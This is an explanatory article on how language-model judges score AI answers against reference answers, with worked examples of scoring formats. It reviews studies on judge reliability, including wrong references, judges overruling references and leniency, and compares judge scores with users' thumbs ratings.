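# Scoring AI answers against human references with a language-model judge, and checking the scores against users' thumbs ratings

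## What is being compared, and why?

In AI evaluation, a judge is a language model that developers prompt to grade another model's answer. The judge receives the question, the answer and grading instructions, and returns a grade. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all the grading that simple word-counting programs could not do. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) traced the change in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, which covers 3,334 research papers on natural language generation (NLG), the field that studies software that writes text. Fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 used a judge. In 2025, 46% did, more than the 43% that used human evaluation.

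Many judges work with a reference, which is an answer that a person wrote or approved. Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant how long a refund takes. The reference reads "Refunds reach your card within five working days", and the assistant replies "You should have the money back in about a week". The judge gets both texts and grades how well they agree. This grade is the closeness score, and it can be a yes or no or a number on a scale. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, a guide for practitioners, fairly describes this grading as "a more sophisticated form of fuzzy-matching". Teams can buy a ready-made judge. Microsoft's documentation page *Textual similarity evaluators (classic)* describes one that compares the meaning of a response with that of the expected response, or "ground truth".

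A judge can also work without a reference, using the question, the answer and perhaps the documents that the assistant looked up. Such a reference-free judge suits live traffic, where users ask questions for which nobody has written a reference answer.

The other measurement comes from users, who can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under each answer. Türkmen and Keleş (2026), in *Whom to Trust?*, describe a typical arrangement at Trendyol, Türkiye's largest e-commerce platform, where an assistant answers shoppers' questions about products. Shoppers can report whether they are satisfied with an answer, and those who aren't can also pick one of four reasons: irrelevant, insufficient or incomplete, unclear, and misleading or incorrect. Türkmen and Keleş regard this feedback as their most accurate measure of user experience, and Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, call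 user feedback such as thumbs ratings the gold standard for public-facing applications.

Comparing text with a reference is much older than using language-model judges. BLEU, a 2002 metric for machine translation, counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with the reference and penalises very short output. *ROUGE* (2004) applied the same idea to summaries, counting the words, sequences and word pairs that a machine's summary shares with summaries by people. By 2010, as Reiter recounts in *NLG Evaluation* (2026), the two had effectively become standards. Their weakness is that a sentence can keep its meaning while nearly all its words change. In an example from *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". The paper's own metric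 turns each word or piece of a word into a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence (an embedding), pairs it with the most similar vector in the other text, and averages the similarities. Language-model judges replaced the fixed formula with written instructions to a general-purpose model. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) listed "reference-guided grading" as one of three ways to use a judge, beside scoring a single answer and choosing between two. They wanted it for mathematics, because GPT-4 accepted wrong answers even to problems that it could solve when asked separately. In 20 trials on ten maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times with the ordinary prompt and 3 times with a reference in the prompt. That reference was GPT-4's own independent answer, not a person's, so the experiment is a precursor of the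 closeness score more than an example of it. Yang and colleagues found that researchers still report BLEU and ROUGE, mostly alongside the newer measures.

### Why teams want a stand-in

Once the references exist, a closeness score costs a fraction of what human grading costs. A team can score every answer that has a reference, then repeat the scoring on the same questions for each new version of the assistant. Thumbs ratings can't be collected this way, because an answer must first reach a user, who must then choose to rate it. *From Metrics to Meaning*, by Zhao, Patterson and colleagues, describes an Amazon chatbot whose users rated roughly 3% of answers. They describe automated metrics as abundant but hard to interpret in practical terms, and user feedback as meaningful but scarce.

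Timing matters at least as much as quantity, because ratings arrive after release, when bad answers have already done harm. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* argues more generally that teams without automated tests tend to discover problems in production, where fixing one failure creates others. Zhao and colleagues tested a revised chatbot on questions that users had already asked, and scored the new answers without showing them to anyone. A live A/B experiment, in which some users get the old version and some the new, is a stronger test, but Türkmen and Keleş find such experiments expensive and slow to repeat. A prototype may also have hardly any users to ask, a problem Ryan and colleagues set out to address.

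A less obvious motive is that scores are hard to interpret on their own. One metric for the Amazon chatbot measures how completely the retrieved documents cover the user's question. Between February and March it fell from 0.71 to 0.48. Zhao and colleagues could not tell from the number whether they had a minor issue with source quality or a serious gap in the assistant's knowledge, or whether a fall of 0.28 would have been meaningfully worse. A closeness score has the same problem. If a team knew how many more users are unhappy when the score drops by a given amount, it would know whether to fix the problem immediately.

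A surrogate is a measure that people use in place of the outcome they care about because it is cheaper or quicker to obtain. In drug trials, for example, researchers may track blood pressure because strokes take years to count. A surrogate is useful only if it changes with the outcome. Many teams therefore take the answers that have both a closeness score and a thumbs rating and check whether higher-scoring answers tend to get more thumbs-up. If they do, the team may feel entitled to monitor the score alone.

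The thumbs rating is itself a proxy for user satisfaction, meaning whether the user was content with the answer. The team gets ratings only from users who choose to click, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that people click mainly after particularly good or bad experiences. If so, the rated answers differ from the unrated ones, and conclusions drawn from them suffer from selection bias. A correlation between closeness scores and thumbs ratings therefore relates one proxy to another, and the team doesn't know how satisfied users were with most answers.

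### Closeness, correctness and satisfaction

A closeness score measures how similar an answer is to the reference, not whether the answer is right. A close answer is usually right, because people try to write correct references, but a reference can go out of date. In the refund example, suppose the shop has since moved from five working days to ten and nobody has updated the reference. An assistant that correctly replies "ten working days" would then score lower for closeness than one that replies "five".

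The two also differ when a question has several good answers. A user whose printer has gone offline might fix it by restarting it or by reinstalling the driver, but an answer that suggests the driver will look poor against a reference that mentions only the restart. Reiter goes further. Language models now sometimes write better than people do, and he argues that comparing an answer with a human one makes no sense if developers expect it to be better. This objection is strong for advice and explanation, where a reference is one decent answer among many. It is much weaker for the refund question, because there is only one refund period and an assistant cannot improve on it by writing better.

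Correctness and satisfaction can differ for a different reason, which is that people mostly ask questions because they do not know the answer. The Trendyol assistant composes its replies from earlier questions and answers about similar products. Shoppers never see that material, so a reply that contradicts it can still look good to them. Türkmen and Keleş therefore call shoppers' verdicts unreliable where the retrieved material was only weakly related to the question. They are right if the verdicts are supposed to measure correctness. But the verdicts may still record satisfaction accurately, since a misinformed shopper can be happy with a reply, at least until the product arrives.

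Users can also be unhappy with an answer that contains no errors. "Your warranty expired in March" may be correct and close to the reference but still unwelcome. Other answers leave something out. Among the dissatisfied Trendyol shoppers, 62.3% gave "insufficient/incomplete" as the reason and only 14.2% gave "misleading/incorrect", though they will have missed some errors for the reason just described.

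The link between an answer's closeness to the reference and users' satisfaction therefore depends entirely on the reference. If the reference is accurate, complete and written by someone who knows what customers ask next, users will probably like an answer that is close to it. But even a judge that grades every answer flawlessly might produce scores that have little to do with user satisfaction if the references are terse statements of policy.

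### Validation against experts and validation against users

Validating a judge means showing that its grades agree with an outside standard. Ryan and colleagues call this agreement criterion validity, a term from testing theory. The standard can be expert graders' verdicts or users' reactions, and it is not always clear which one a published claim of "agreement with humans" refers to.

In an expert validation, knowledgeable people grade a sample of answers on the same criteria as the judge. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) sets out a fairly strict version for judges that score the accuracy of answers. The judge's scores must first correlate with the consensus of human annotators at 0.80 or more, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. That is not enough by itself, because a judge that marks every answer one point too high still correlates perfectly. The next step therefore uses Cohen's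 kappa, which measures agreement between two raters beyond what their overall rates would produce by chance. Pairs of human annotators reached an average kappa of 0.801. A judge passes as human-like if

z = (κ − 0.801) / σ

lies between −1 and 1, where κ is the judge's average kappa with the annotators and σ is the standard deviation of the human figures. In plain words, the judge must agree with people about as well as people agree with each other.

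A user validation compares the judge's grades with what people did while using the product. Türkmen and Keleş ran one on about 150,000 Trendyol interactions. They prompted several judges to decide whether each answer was satisfactory, then compared those decisions with the shoppers' own.

Disagreement with the judge means something different when it comes from an expert than when it comes from a user. An expert who has the reference and the judge's instructions is doing the same task as the judge, so when their scores differ, one of them is probably wrong. A user has never seen the reference and is rating something else, roughly whether the answer helped, so the user and the judge can differ without either being wrong. A judge that agrees closely with experts may therefore still track users' ratings poorly. In the Amazon work, subject-matter experts had rated the chatbot's answers on the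 same six dimensions as the automated metrics, with what Zhao and colleagues call "reasonable alignment". Zhao and colleagues still considered the link between such metrics and user satisfaction unclear enough to need a separate study.

Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with votes from both experts and members of the public. The 58 experts, mostly graduate students, cast around 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time on the opening questions, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. Another 3,000 votes came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better reply. GPT-4 agreed with those visitors 87% of the time. With ties included, agreement drops to 66% for the experts and 64% for the visitors, where random choice would give 33%. These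 are good results for a judge that picks between two answers. But a thumbs rating is a reaction to a single answer, and the visitors' questions mostly had no reference, so the 87% doesn't show how well scores for closeness to a reference would match thumbs ratings.

The Amazon and Trendyol judges also scored answers without a reference answer, although the Trendyol judges were given the retrieved questions and answers. Validation of any kind is also less common than the popularity of judges suggests. Yang and colleagues found an explicit check of the judge against human evaluation in only 16% of the papers from 2025.

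### The help-desk example

The later arithmetic uses an invented example in which a help-desk assistant answers 10,000 questions, and the company has a reference answer for each one. Each of the assistant's answers either matches its reference or does not. Because the numbers are invented, the table can also show whether each user was satisfied, which no real help desk fully knows.

| | Matches the reference | Does not match | Total |
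| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User satisfied | 6,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| User not satisfied | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Total | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |

Users rate 400 of the 10,000 answers, giving 300 a thumbs-up and 100 a thumbs-down.

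## How does a judge score an answer against a reference?

Suppose a customer asks a shoe shop's assistant how to return a pair of shoes. The shop's reference reads: "You have 30 days from delivery. The shoes must be unworn. Print the returns label from your account page. Your refund will reach your card within five working days." That makes four claims. Here are three replies that the assistant might give:

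- The full answer gives all four claims and adds four true ones: returns are free, any post office accepts the parcel, the shop emails the customer when the parcel arrives, and exchanges follow the same steps.
- The short answer gives the first three claims and nothing else.
- The wrong answer gives the first three claims, then promises the refund within two working days.

Most people would probably rank the replies in that order, though a customer in a hurry might like the short answer best. A judge's ranking depends heavily on the scoring format, and with one of the most popular formats, the judge ranks the full answer last.

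### From prompt to number

A program first assembles the judge's prompt from a template. Promptfoo's *Factuality*, a documentation page for a language-model testing tool, has a short example with slots for the question, the reference and the answer, followed by a list of possible grades. Many prompts also assign a role. The ready-made correctness prompt in OpenEvals, an evaluation software package, first assigns the model the role of expert data labeler and then sets out a rubric, a list of what a correct answer must do. Snowflake, a data company, adds a few graded examples to its judges' prompts. Its judges work without a reference, but examples are also useful with one, for instance to show that "about a week" is an acceptable paraphrase of "five working days".

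The judge's prompt should include the question because a reference often makes little sense without it. "Yes, within 30 days" could answer many questions. In *Climate Finance Bench*, Mankour, Chafai and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on 330 answers about companies' climate reports, which people had already labelled correct, incomplete or incorrect. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B as judge, adding the question raised exact agreement with the human labels from 50.0% to 54.2%, a gain of only 14 answers. Switching to a stronger judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, helped much more, with 68.7% agreement, but including the question adds almost nothing to the cost of running the judge.

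The judge then replies in a form that a program can read. Mankour and colleagues had the judge return only a number, with 0 for incorrect, 1 for incomplete and 2 for correct. Promptfoo accepts either a single letter or a structured record with a category and a reason. In *RAGalyst*, Gao, Pham and colleagues (2025) had the judge give a score between 0 and 1 with a written rationale. They also used prompt optimisation, an automatic search for instructions that bring the judge's scores closer to human ones. Writing a rationale makes each grading more expensive, but it helps a reviewer find out why an answer scored badly.

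Finally, the program converts the judge's reply into a number, usually between 0 and 1. If the scale runs from 0 to 5, the program can divide by 5. But some tools use scales that start at 1, such as DataRobot, which grades correctness against a reference from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Dividing those grades by 5 would give the worst answer 0.2 instead of 0, so the program should subtract 1 and then divide by 4.

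### One grade for the whole answer

The simplest format is a verdict of correct or incorrect. The software company Splunk offers this format in *Ground Truth Adherence*, where the judge decides whether a response is equivalent to the expected one. A competitor on AIcrowd, a machine-learning contest site, posted the rules of another such judge in the forum thread *Ground Truth (ans_full) and Auto Eavluation*. An answer passes if it captures all the key information in the reference, whatever the wording, and fails if it contains incorrect information or lacks essential details. Under these rules, the shoe shop's full answer passes and the wrong answer fails. If the refund time is essential, the short answer also fails and scores the same as the wrong one.

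A graded scale lets the judge give partial credit. Tonic Validate, a tool for evaluating assistants that look up documents before answering, has a metric called answer similarity. According to its *RAG metrics reference*, the judge grades how well the response matches the reference from 0 to 5, and the tool divides the result by 5 when it combines several metrics. In an example from LlamaIndex, a software framework that works with Tonic Validate, the question is what makes Sam Altman a good founder, and the reference is that he is smart and has a great force of will. The answer mentions only that he is smart, and it scores 3.0. It gives half of the reference's content, but the judge's 3, or 0.6 after division, is an overall impression, and another judge might reasonably choose 2.

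Defining each step reduces this freedom. In *Judge's Verdict*, the human annotators gave 1 to an answer that fully addressed the question, 0.5 to one that covered part of it, and 0 to one that failed or conflicted with the facts. The judges in that study used a metric called Answer Accuracy from Ragas, an open-source evaluation library. It works in four steps, which Ragas' *Nvidia Metrics* sets out:

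1. The judge compares the response with the reference and returns 4 if they align exactly, 2 if they align partially, or 0 if the response is inaccurate or addresses a different question.
2. A second prompt repeats the comparison with the roles of response and reference swapped.
3. The program divides each rating by 4.
4. It averages the two results, or uses the valid one if the other is unreadable.

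If S₁ and S₂ are the two ratings, the score is therefore

Answer Accuracy = ½ × (S₁/4 + S₂/4)

Ratings of 4 and 2 give 0.75, and the only possible scores from two valid ratings are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The swap is meant to offset any preference the judge has for a text because of its position in the prompt. It may also make added facts harder to distinguish from omitted ones. When the shoe shop's full answer is treated as the reference, the real reference appears to omit four facts. A judge that penalises only omissions would rate the full answer 4 and then 2, and the short answer 2 and then 4, so both would score 0.75.

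Sorting keeps the two cases apart. Promptfoo's judge, which follows a method from OpenAI's evaluation software, puts each answer into one of five categories:

| Relation of the answer to the reference | Default score |
| --- | --- |
| Subset: gives only part of the reference, consistently | 1 |
| Superset: gives the reference and more, consistently | 1 |
| Equivalent: gives the same details | 1 |
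| Disagreement: contradicts the reference | 0 |
| Different, but in ways that do not matter for factuality | 1 |

The full answer is a superset of the reference and passes. But the short answer, a subset, also gets 1, as would a reply that said only "The shoes must be unworn." With the default scores, the format mainly detects contradictions. That may suit a factuality test, but it is too lenient for a closeness score. Promptfoo lets users change the scores, so a team could give subsets 0.5. Because the tool stores a category as well as a number, the team can make that change later without running the judge again.

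### Counting claims

Claim counting replaces the overall impression with many small decisions. In Ragas' *Factual Correctness*, a language model first breaks the response and the reference into separate claims. It then checks which claims in one text the other supports, a task that researchers call natural language inference. This gives three counts:

- True positives (TP) are claims in the response that the reference also contains.
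- False positives (FP) are claims in the response that the reference does not contain.
- False negatives (FN) are claims in the reference that the response does not contain.

Precision is TP/(TP + FP), the share of the response's claims that appear in the reference. Recall is TP/(TP + FN), the share of the reference's claims that appear in the response. By default Ragas combines precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean, which simplifies to

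F1 = TP / (TP + 0.5 × (FP + FN))

The harmonic mean is an average that stays low if either number is low. In Ragas's example, the reference gives the Eiffel Tower's location and height, and the response gives only the location. Precision is 1, recall is 0.5, and F1 is 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67.

The shoe shop's replies come out as follows:

- Full answer: 4 / (4 + 0.5 × 4) = 0.67
- Short answer: 3 / (3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.86
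- Wrong answer: 3 / (3 + 0.5 × 2) = 0.75

The full answer scores lowest, below a reply that gives the customer a false refund date. The judge sorted every claim correctly, but a claim counts as a false positive if the reference lacks it, even if it is true. Mentioning free postage therefore lowers the score as much as inventing a fee would. Two extra claims reduce a complete answer's score to 4/(4 + 0.5 × 2) = 0.80, which is below the short answer's score.

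F1 makes more sense for its usual tasks, such as finding all the spam in a mailbox, where flagging any message that isn't spam is a mistake. A reference answer about returning shoes doesn't include every true and useful thing someone could say. F1 suits a closeness score only if the references include everything a good answer should contain.

The score also depends on how finely the model splits the text into claims. Ragas controls this with a setting called atomicity. High atomicity splits a sentence about Einstein's nationality, his theory of relativity and his work on quantum mechanics into three claims, while low atomicity keeps it as one. If the model merged the full answer's four extras into a single claim, F1 would rise from 0.67 to 4/(4 + 0.5) = 0.89, even though the answer had not changed. A second setting, coverage, controls how many of a sentence's details become claims. A team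 comparing versions of an assistant has to keep both settings fixed.

An older, related method, described in Ragas' *Answer Correctness*, takes a weighted average of F1 and the similarity of the two texts' embeddings. *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues, 2024) reports default weights of 0.75 for F1 and 0.25 for similarity. The similarity term rewards close wording, which is probably why a reply with "Jan 15" in place of the reference's "January 15" scores 0.95 in Ragas's example. The term hardly helps in the shoe shop example, because the full answer would overtake the short one only if its similarity to the reference were higher by 0.57, which is unlikely for two replies on the same subject.

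Claim counting shows a reviewer which claims were missing or wrong, whereas Answer Accuracy returns only a number. However, it takes three model calls instead of two and processes much more text. In *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues took 100 reference answers and produced five versions of each, from a faithful paraphrase to one with many altered dates, names and other details. Ragas's claim counting tracked the increasing errors more closely than judges that scored the answers directly. But the experiment altered facts within answers and did not add true ones, so it is not evidence that F1 is reliable for answers longer than their references.

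### Separating useful extras from padding

The organisers of LiveRAG, a 2025 competition, designed a score that treats extra claims less crudely. Teams built systems that search a fixed collection of web pages, and 25 of them answered 500 questions within two hours. The reference answers came from a question generator rather than from people, but the method works equally well with references that people wrote. Carmel, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *SIGIR 2025*, describe how Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted claims from each reference and classified them as direct, useful or useless for answering the question. It then checked each direct or useful claim against the system's answer. A claim gets 1 if the answer implies it, 0 if the answer is silent about it, and −1 if the answer contradicts it. The organisers combined these values into a coverage score:

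Coverage = 0.7 × (average over direct claims) + 0.3 × (average over useful claims)

If the reference has no useful claims, the direct claims take the full weight.

To measure padding, the judge also extracted and classified the claims in the answer itself. With D direct claims and I useless ones,

Relatedness = D / (D + I)

Useful claims do not appear in this formula, so including them does not lower the score. The correctness score is the harmonic mean of coverage and relatedness, which the organisers rescaled to run from −1 to 2.

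These scores are before rescaling and treat all four claims in the shoe shop's reference as direct. The short answer has coverage 0.75 and relatedness 1, which gives 0.86 as before. The wrong answer's coverage is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, because the false refund date cancels one of the correct claims, and its score falls to 0.67. The full answer has perfect coverage, so its score depends on whether the judge recognises its four extra claims as useful. It scores 1 if the judge does, and 0.67, the same as under F1, if the judge classifies them as useless.

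The table applies the scoring rules to all three replies, treating the refund time as essential.

| Format | Full answer | Short answer | Wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct/incorrect verdict | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Promptfoo's categories, default scores | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Claim precision | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Claim recall | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Claim F1 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| LiveRAG, extras useful | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
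| LiveRAG, extras useless | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

Recall is the easiest fix for a team that already counts claims, because Ragas can report it instead of F1. But recall doesn't count claims that aren't in the reference. The full answer would still score 1 if all four of its extra claims were made up, and the wrong answer gets no additional penalty for its false date.

The format also affects how large an improvement looks. Syarubany and Yoo (2025), in *PentaRAG*, trained a small model further on trivia questions. They scored it on 100 test questions before and after the training, using two of these formats. Tonic Validate's answer similarity rose from 3.77 to 4.07 out of 5, which is a gain of 0.06 when converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Ragas's factual correctness rose from 0.62 to 0.72, a gain of 0.10. A threshold such as "investigate if the score falls by 0.05" therefore means little unless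 the team states which format it applies to.

### Cases that the prompt needs rules for

Extra claims in an answer are the hardest to score, because they may be true, false or irrelevant, and the reference seldom contains enough to tell which. A reasonable rule is to ignore extra claims that do not contradict the reference and check their truth separately. The LiveRAG organisers did this with a second score, faithfulness, which measures how well the retrieved documents support the claims in an answer. To save money, they also graded only the first 300 words of each answer, so key facts after that point earned no credit.

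Someone has to decide which parts of the reference are too essential to omit. The AIcrowd prompt tells the judge to fail answers that are "missing essential details" but doesn't define them, and the competitor who posted it wanted to know whether just "1957" would pass. The people who write the references can settle this best, by marking the claims that every answer needs. Weighting the claims is an alternative, but it can give odd results. If a reference has three direct claims and one useful one, LiveRAG's formula lowers coverage by 0.7/3 = 0.23 for omitting a direct claim and by 0.3 for omitting the useful one. The supposedly less important claim counts for more because it is the only one of its kind. Questions with two parts also need a rule. Langfuse, which makes monitoring software for language-model applications, advises teams to decide explicitly how to score partial answers. Its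 own example judge, which scores relevance rather than closeness to a reference, fails them.

Refusals can get strange scores if nobody plans for them. Roychowdhury and colleagues show two replies from a telecoms assistant that both begin "NO ANSWER FOUND". One scored 0.111 for answer correctness because the judge treated that phrase as a factual claim and listed it as a false positive. The other scored 0.588 because it also mentioned a fact about bandwidth that the judge matched with the reference. Users may have found the two replies about equally unhelpful. Giving refusals their own label avoids this problem, and the team can decide later how to score that label. LiveRAG similarly treated skipped questions as abstentions. References that are themselves refusals, such as "We cannot share another customer's order details", should be an exception, because declining is the right answer there.

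An outdated reference can conflict with what the judge learned in training. If the judge then relies on its training instead, the score becomes an unpredictable mixture of closeness to the reference and agreement with that training. The training may also be out of date, particularly about a shop's current prices or policies. It is safer to have the judge grade strictly against the reference and flag any reference that looks wrong, so that a person can check it.

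When a question has several valid answers, as with the offline printer, the judge needs access to all of them. Gharsallah and colleagues complain that standard tests with one correct answer per question don't account for this variety. A team can score the answer against several references and keep the highest score, or list the alternatives in one reference.

A prompt for the shoe shop that follows these rules might look like this:

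```
You are grading a customer-service answer against a reference.

Question: {question}
Reference: {reference}
Answer to grade: {answer}

The judge first lists the facts in the reference, then marks each one as given, missing or contradicted in the answer. If the reference has alternatives joined by "OR", the answer needs only one of them.

Then choose a grade:
2 = gives every fact and contradicts none
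1 = gives some of the facts and contradicts none
0 = gives none of the facts, or contradicts at least one
R = declines to answer, although the reference does not decline

The judge accepts different wording and ignores extra facts unless they contradict the reference. It grades against the reference even if the reference seems wrong, but in that case it also sets `check_reference` to true.

Example: the reference is "Refunds take five working days" and the
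answer is "You'll have your money in about a week". Grade: 2.

Return JSON with the fields facts, grade, check_reference and reason.
```

Dividing the grade by 2 gives the full answer 1, the short answer 0.5 and the wrong answer 0. The rule for 0 is deliberately strict, since one contradiction removes all credit. If that is too harsh, the team can add a grade for answers that are mostly right. Because the judge lists the facts before it chooses a grade, the team can also calculate recall from the same reply.

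## How reliably do judges apply the reference?

Good judges agree with expert graders almost as well as the experts agree with each other when the reference is correct, but judges can do much worse when it is wrong or missing. Most of the evidence comes from four studies published in 2025 and 2026. Some report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

### What a reference adds

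In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) asked whether a judge can grade answers to questions it can't answer itself. They collected 1,200 responses from six models to 200 questions. Forty questions came from the maths and reasoning parts of MT-Bench, the test set of Zheng and colleagues. The other 160 were new questions about business and finance, each of which took the researchers and their experts about an hour to produce. Three analysts with finance degrees graded every response using a human reference, and marked it wrong if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the 13% of cases in which the analysts reached no clear verdict.

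Five of the models then served as judges. Each graded the responses with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with the human reference. The table shows their kappa with the analysts, first for all questions and then for those the judge itself had answered wrongly.

| Judge | All: none | All: own | All: human | Judge wrong: none | Judge wrong: own | Judge wrong: human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
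| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi 4 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa is 0.48 overall but only 0.21 on the questions it got wrong. Using its own answer as the reference hardly helps there, because that answer is wrong. The human reference raises kappa to 0.67, probably because the judge only has to compare two texts instead of solving the problem. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, grades better with a human reference (0.63) than GPT-4o does with its own (0.52).

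Krumdick and colleagues also tested whether a language model was necessary once a good reference existed. They had each method pick the correct response from a pair. BLEU reached a kappa of 0.02, ROUGE 0.26 and the best embedding model 0.38, while the judges with human references ranged from 0.50 to 0.87. One weakness is that the analysts saw the same references as the judges. If a reference was wrong, both could make the same mistake, which would count as agreement. The researchers had each new reference checked at least twice, so this probably didn't happen often.

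The benefit looks smaller in Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, where GPT-4o wrote the references and the questions often had no single right answer. The study tested 11 open-weight judges on 1,385 pairs of answers from five datasets. Human annotators had chosen the better answer in each pair. The judges agreed with the annotators 72.3% of the time with a standard prompt and no reference, and 79.1% of the time with a new prompt and a reference.

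The reference accounts for only part of that 6.8-point gain. Shi and colleagues' own prompt without a reference reached 73.7%, so a fairer estimate of the reference's effect is 5.4 points. The instructions also mattered, since adding the reference to an existing prompt with little guidance on how to use it gave only 74.0%. The best prompt instructed the judge to check facts against the reference and to discourage content that went beyond it. That last instruction, like F1, suits a team only if its references are complete.

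Weaker judges gained the most from a reference. Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 60.1% to 77.5%, but Llama 3.1 70B's rose only from 85.2% to 85.9%. Shi and colleagues also had judges rate one answer at a time from 1 to 5, which is more like closeness scoring, and checked whether the answer annotators preferred got the higher rating. In this test, adding a reference raised average accuracy from 67.8% to 73.6% for the 11 judges, and from 80.0% to 81.7% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

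References also reduce self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges passed their own wrong answers more often than others' wrong answers, and that a human reference narrowed the gap. Newer models still show self-preference in some settings. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), GPT-5.5 chose between pairs of answers that medical specialists had also compared. It favoured its own answers so strongly that its ranking of the models correlated negatively with the specialists' (Kendall's tau = −0.2). By contrast, *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) reports no systematic self-preference among three leading judges that used the same rubric as physicians. Because the two studies used different tasks, this is only weak evidence that written standards reduce self-preference.

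### Wrong references

Reference answers can be wrong. Krumdick and colleagues examined the 40 references that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's maths and reasoning questions, and found that 15 were incorrect or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3.

To measure the damage, they edited good references so that the style stayed the same but the final answer was wrong. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, kappa with the analysts was:

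- 0.69 with human references
- 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, after people had confirmed that they were correct
- 0.50 with references from unrelated questions
- 0.46 with no reference
- 0.21 with the wrong references

The difference between 0.69 and 0.61 was not statistically significant. A team can therefore let a model draft its references if a person checks each one. Using the judge's own answers as references may still increase self-preference, so a different model should write the drafts.

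The figure of 0.21 largely reflects errors in the references rather than in how the judges applied them. The analysts graded whether responses were true, so a judge that followed a wrong reference perfectly would disagree with them about every correct response. The judges in this test did fail most correct responses, and those grades were right as a measure of closeness to the reference. If a tenth of a shop's references were out of date, an assistant that always gave the correct answer would score only 90% with a judge that followed the references perfectly.

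Krumdick and colleagues saw a few cases in which a judge identified the reference as wrong and still graded the response correctly. The `check_reference` field in the shoe shop prompt may therefore catch some bad references, but it can't replace human review.

### Judges that overrule the reference

A judge asked to score how closely an answer matches a reference makes an error if it corrects a wrong reference, though the correction might look helpful if it were scoring truth. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They took about 3,450 questions from four datasets and replaced each correct reference with a wrong one. For each question, they prepared one answer that matched the original reference and another that matched the replacement. The right grade depended only on whether the answer matched the reference in the prompt, so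 the study needed no expert graders, although people checked the materials.

There were two main kinds of replacement. A random replacement was an answer of the same type, such as a person's name or a number, taken from another question. A plausible replacement was a believable mistake, such as saying that Iceland consists of a series of glaciers instead of volcanoes. The table shows how accurately five of the 13 judges graded on SciQ, a set of science questions on which most judges did especially badly.

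| Judge | Original → random replacement | Original → plausible replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% → 56.7% | 98.7% → 82.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

GPT-4o usually erred by rejecting answers that matched the reference. With random replacements on SciQ, it accepted only 14% of such answers. In one example from another dataset, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the reference and the answer were both Bing Russell. The judge marked the answer incorrect because the enemy is actually Shere Khan.

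Three further results suggest that knowledge from training caused these errors. The drop in accuracy almost disappeared when the replacement matched the answer the judge would have given. It was larger when the replacement was a famous person, and smaller for facts that change quickly. Changing the prompt helped only partly. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced its drop on SciQ with random replacements from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason before grading increased the drop to 66.2 points.

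Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable judges don't solve the problem, but this is too pessimistic for recent reasoning models. GPT-5 barely made the error, accepting 98.8% of the answers that matched a random replacement on SciQ. Most of its remaining mistakes were accepting true answers that contradicted the reference. The reasoning version of Qwen3 also did far better than the ordinary one. The results do support the conclusion for model size, since some larger Qwen models did worse than smaller ones.

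Judges probably rarely overrule the reference in customer service. A judge is unlikely to have learned one shop's refund period in training, and an outdated period would still look plausible. Overruling is a bigger risk for general knowledge, such as science or medicine. For most help desks, wrong references are the more serious concern, and a judge that follows references more closely will also reproduce more of their errors.

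### Lenient judges

A judge can use a correct reference and still score answers too high. *Judge's Verdict* was the largest of the four studies, with 54 judges and 1,994 answers. Three experts graded each answer against a reference. Of the 54 judges, 36 reached the required correlation of 0.80 with the experts' average grades, but only 27 also reached the required kappa.

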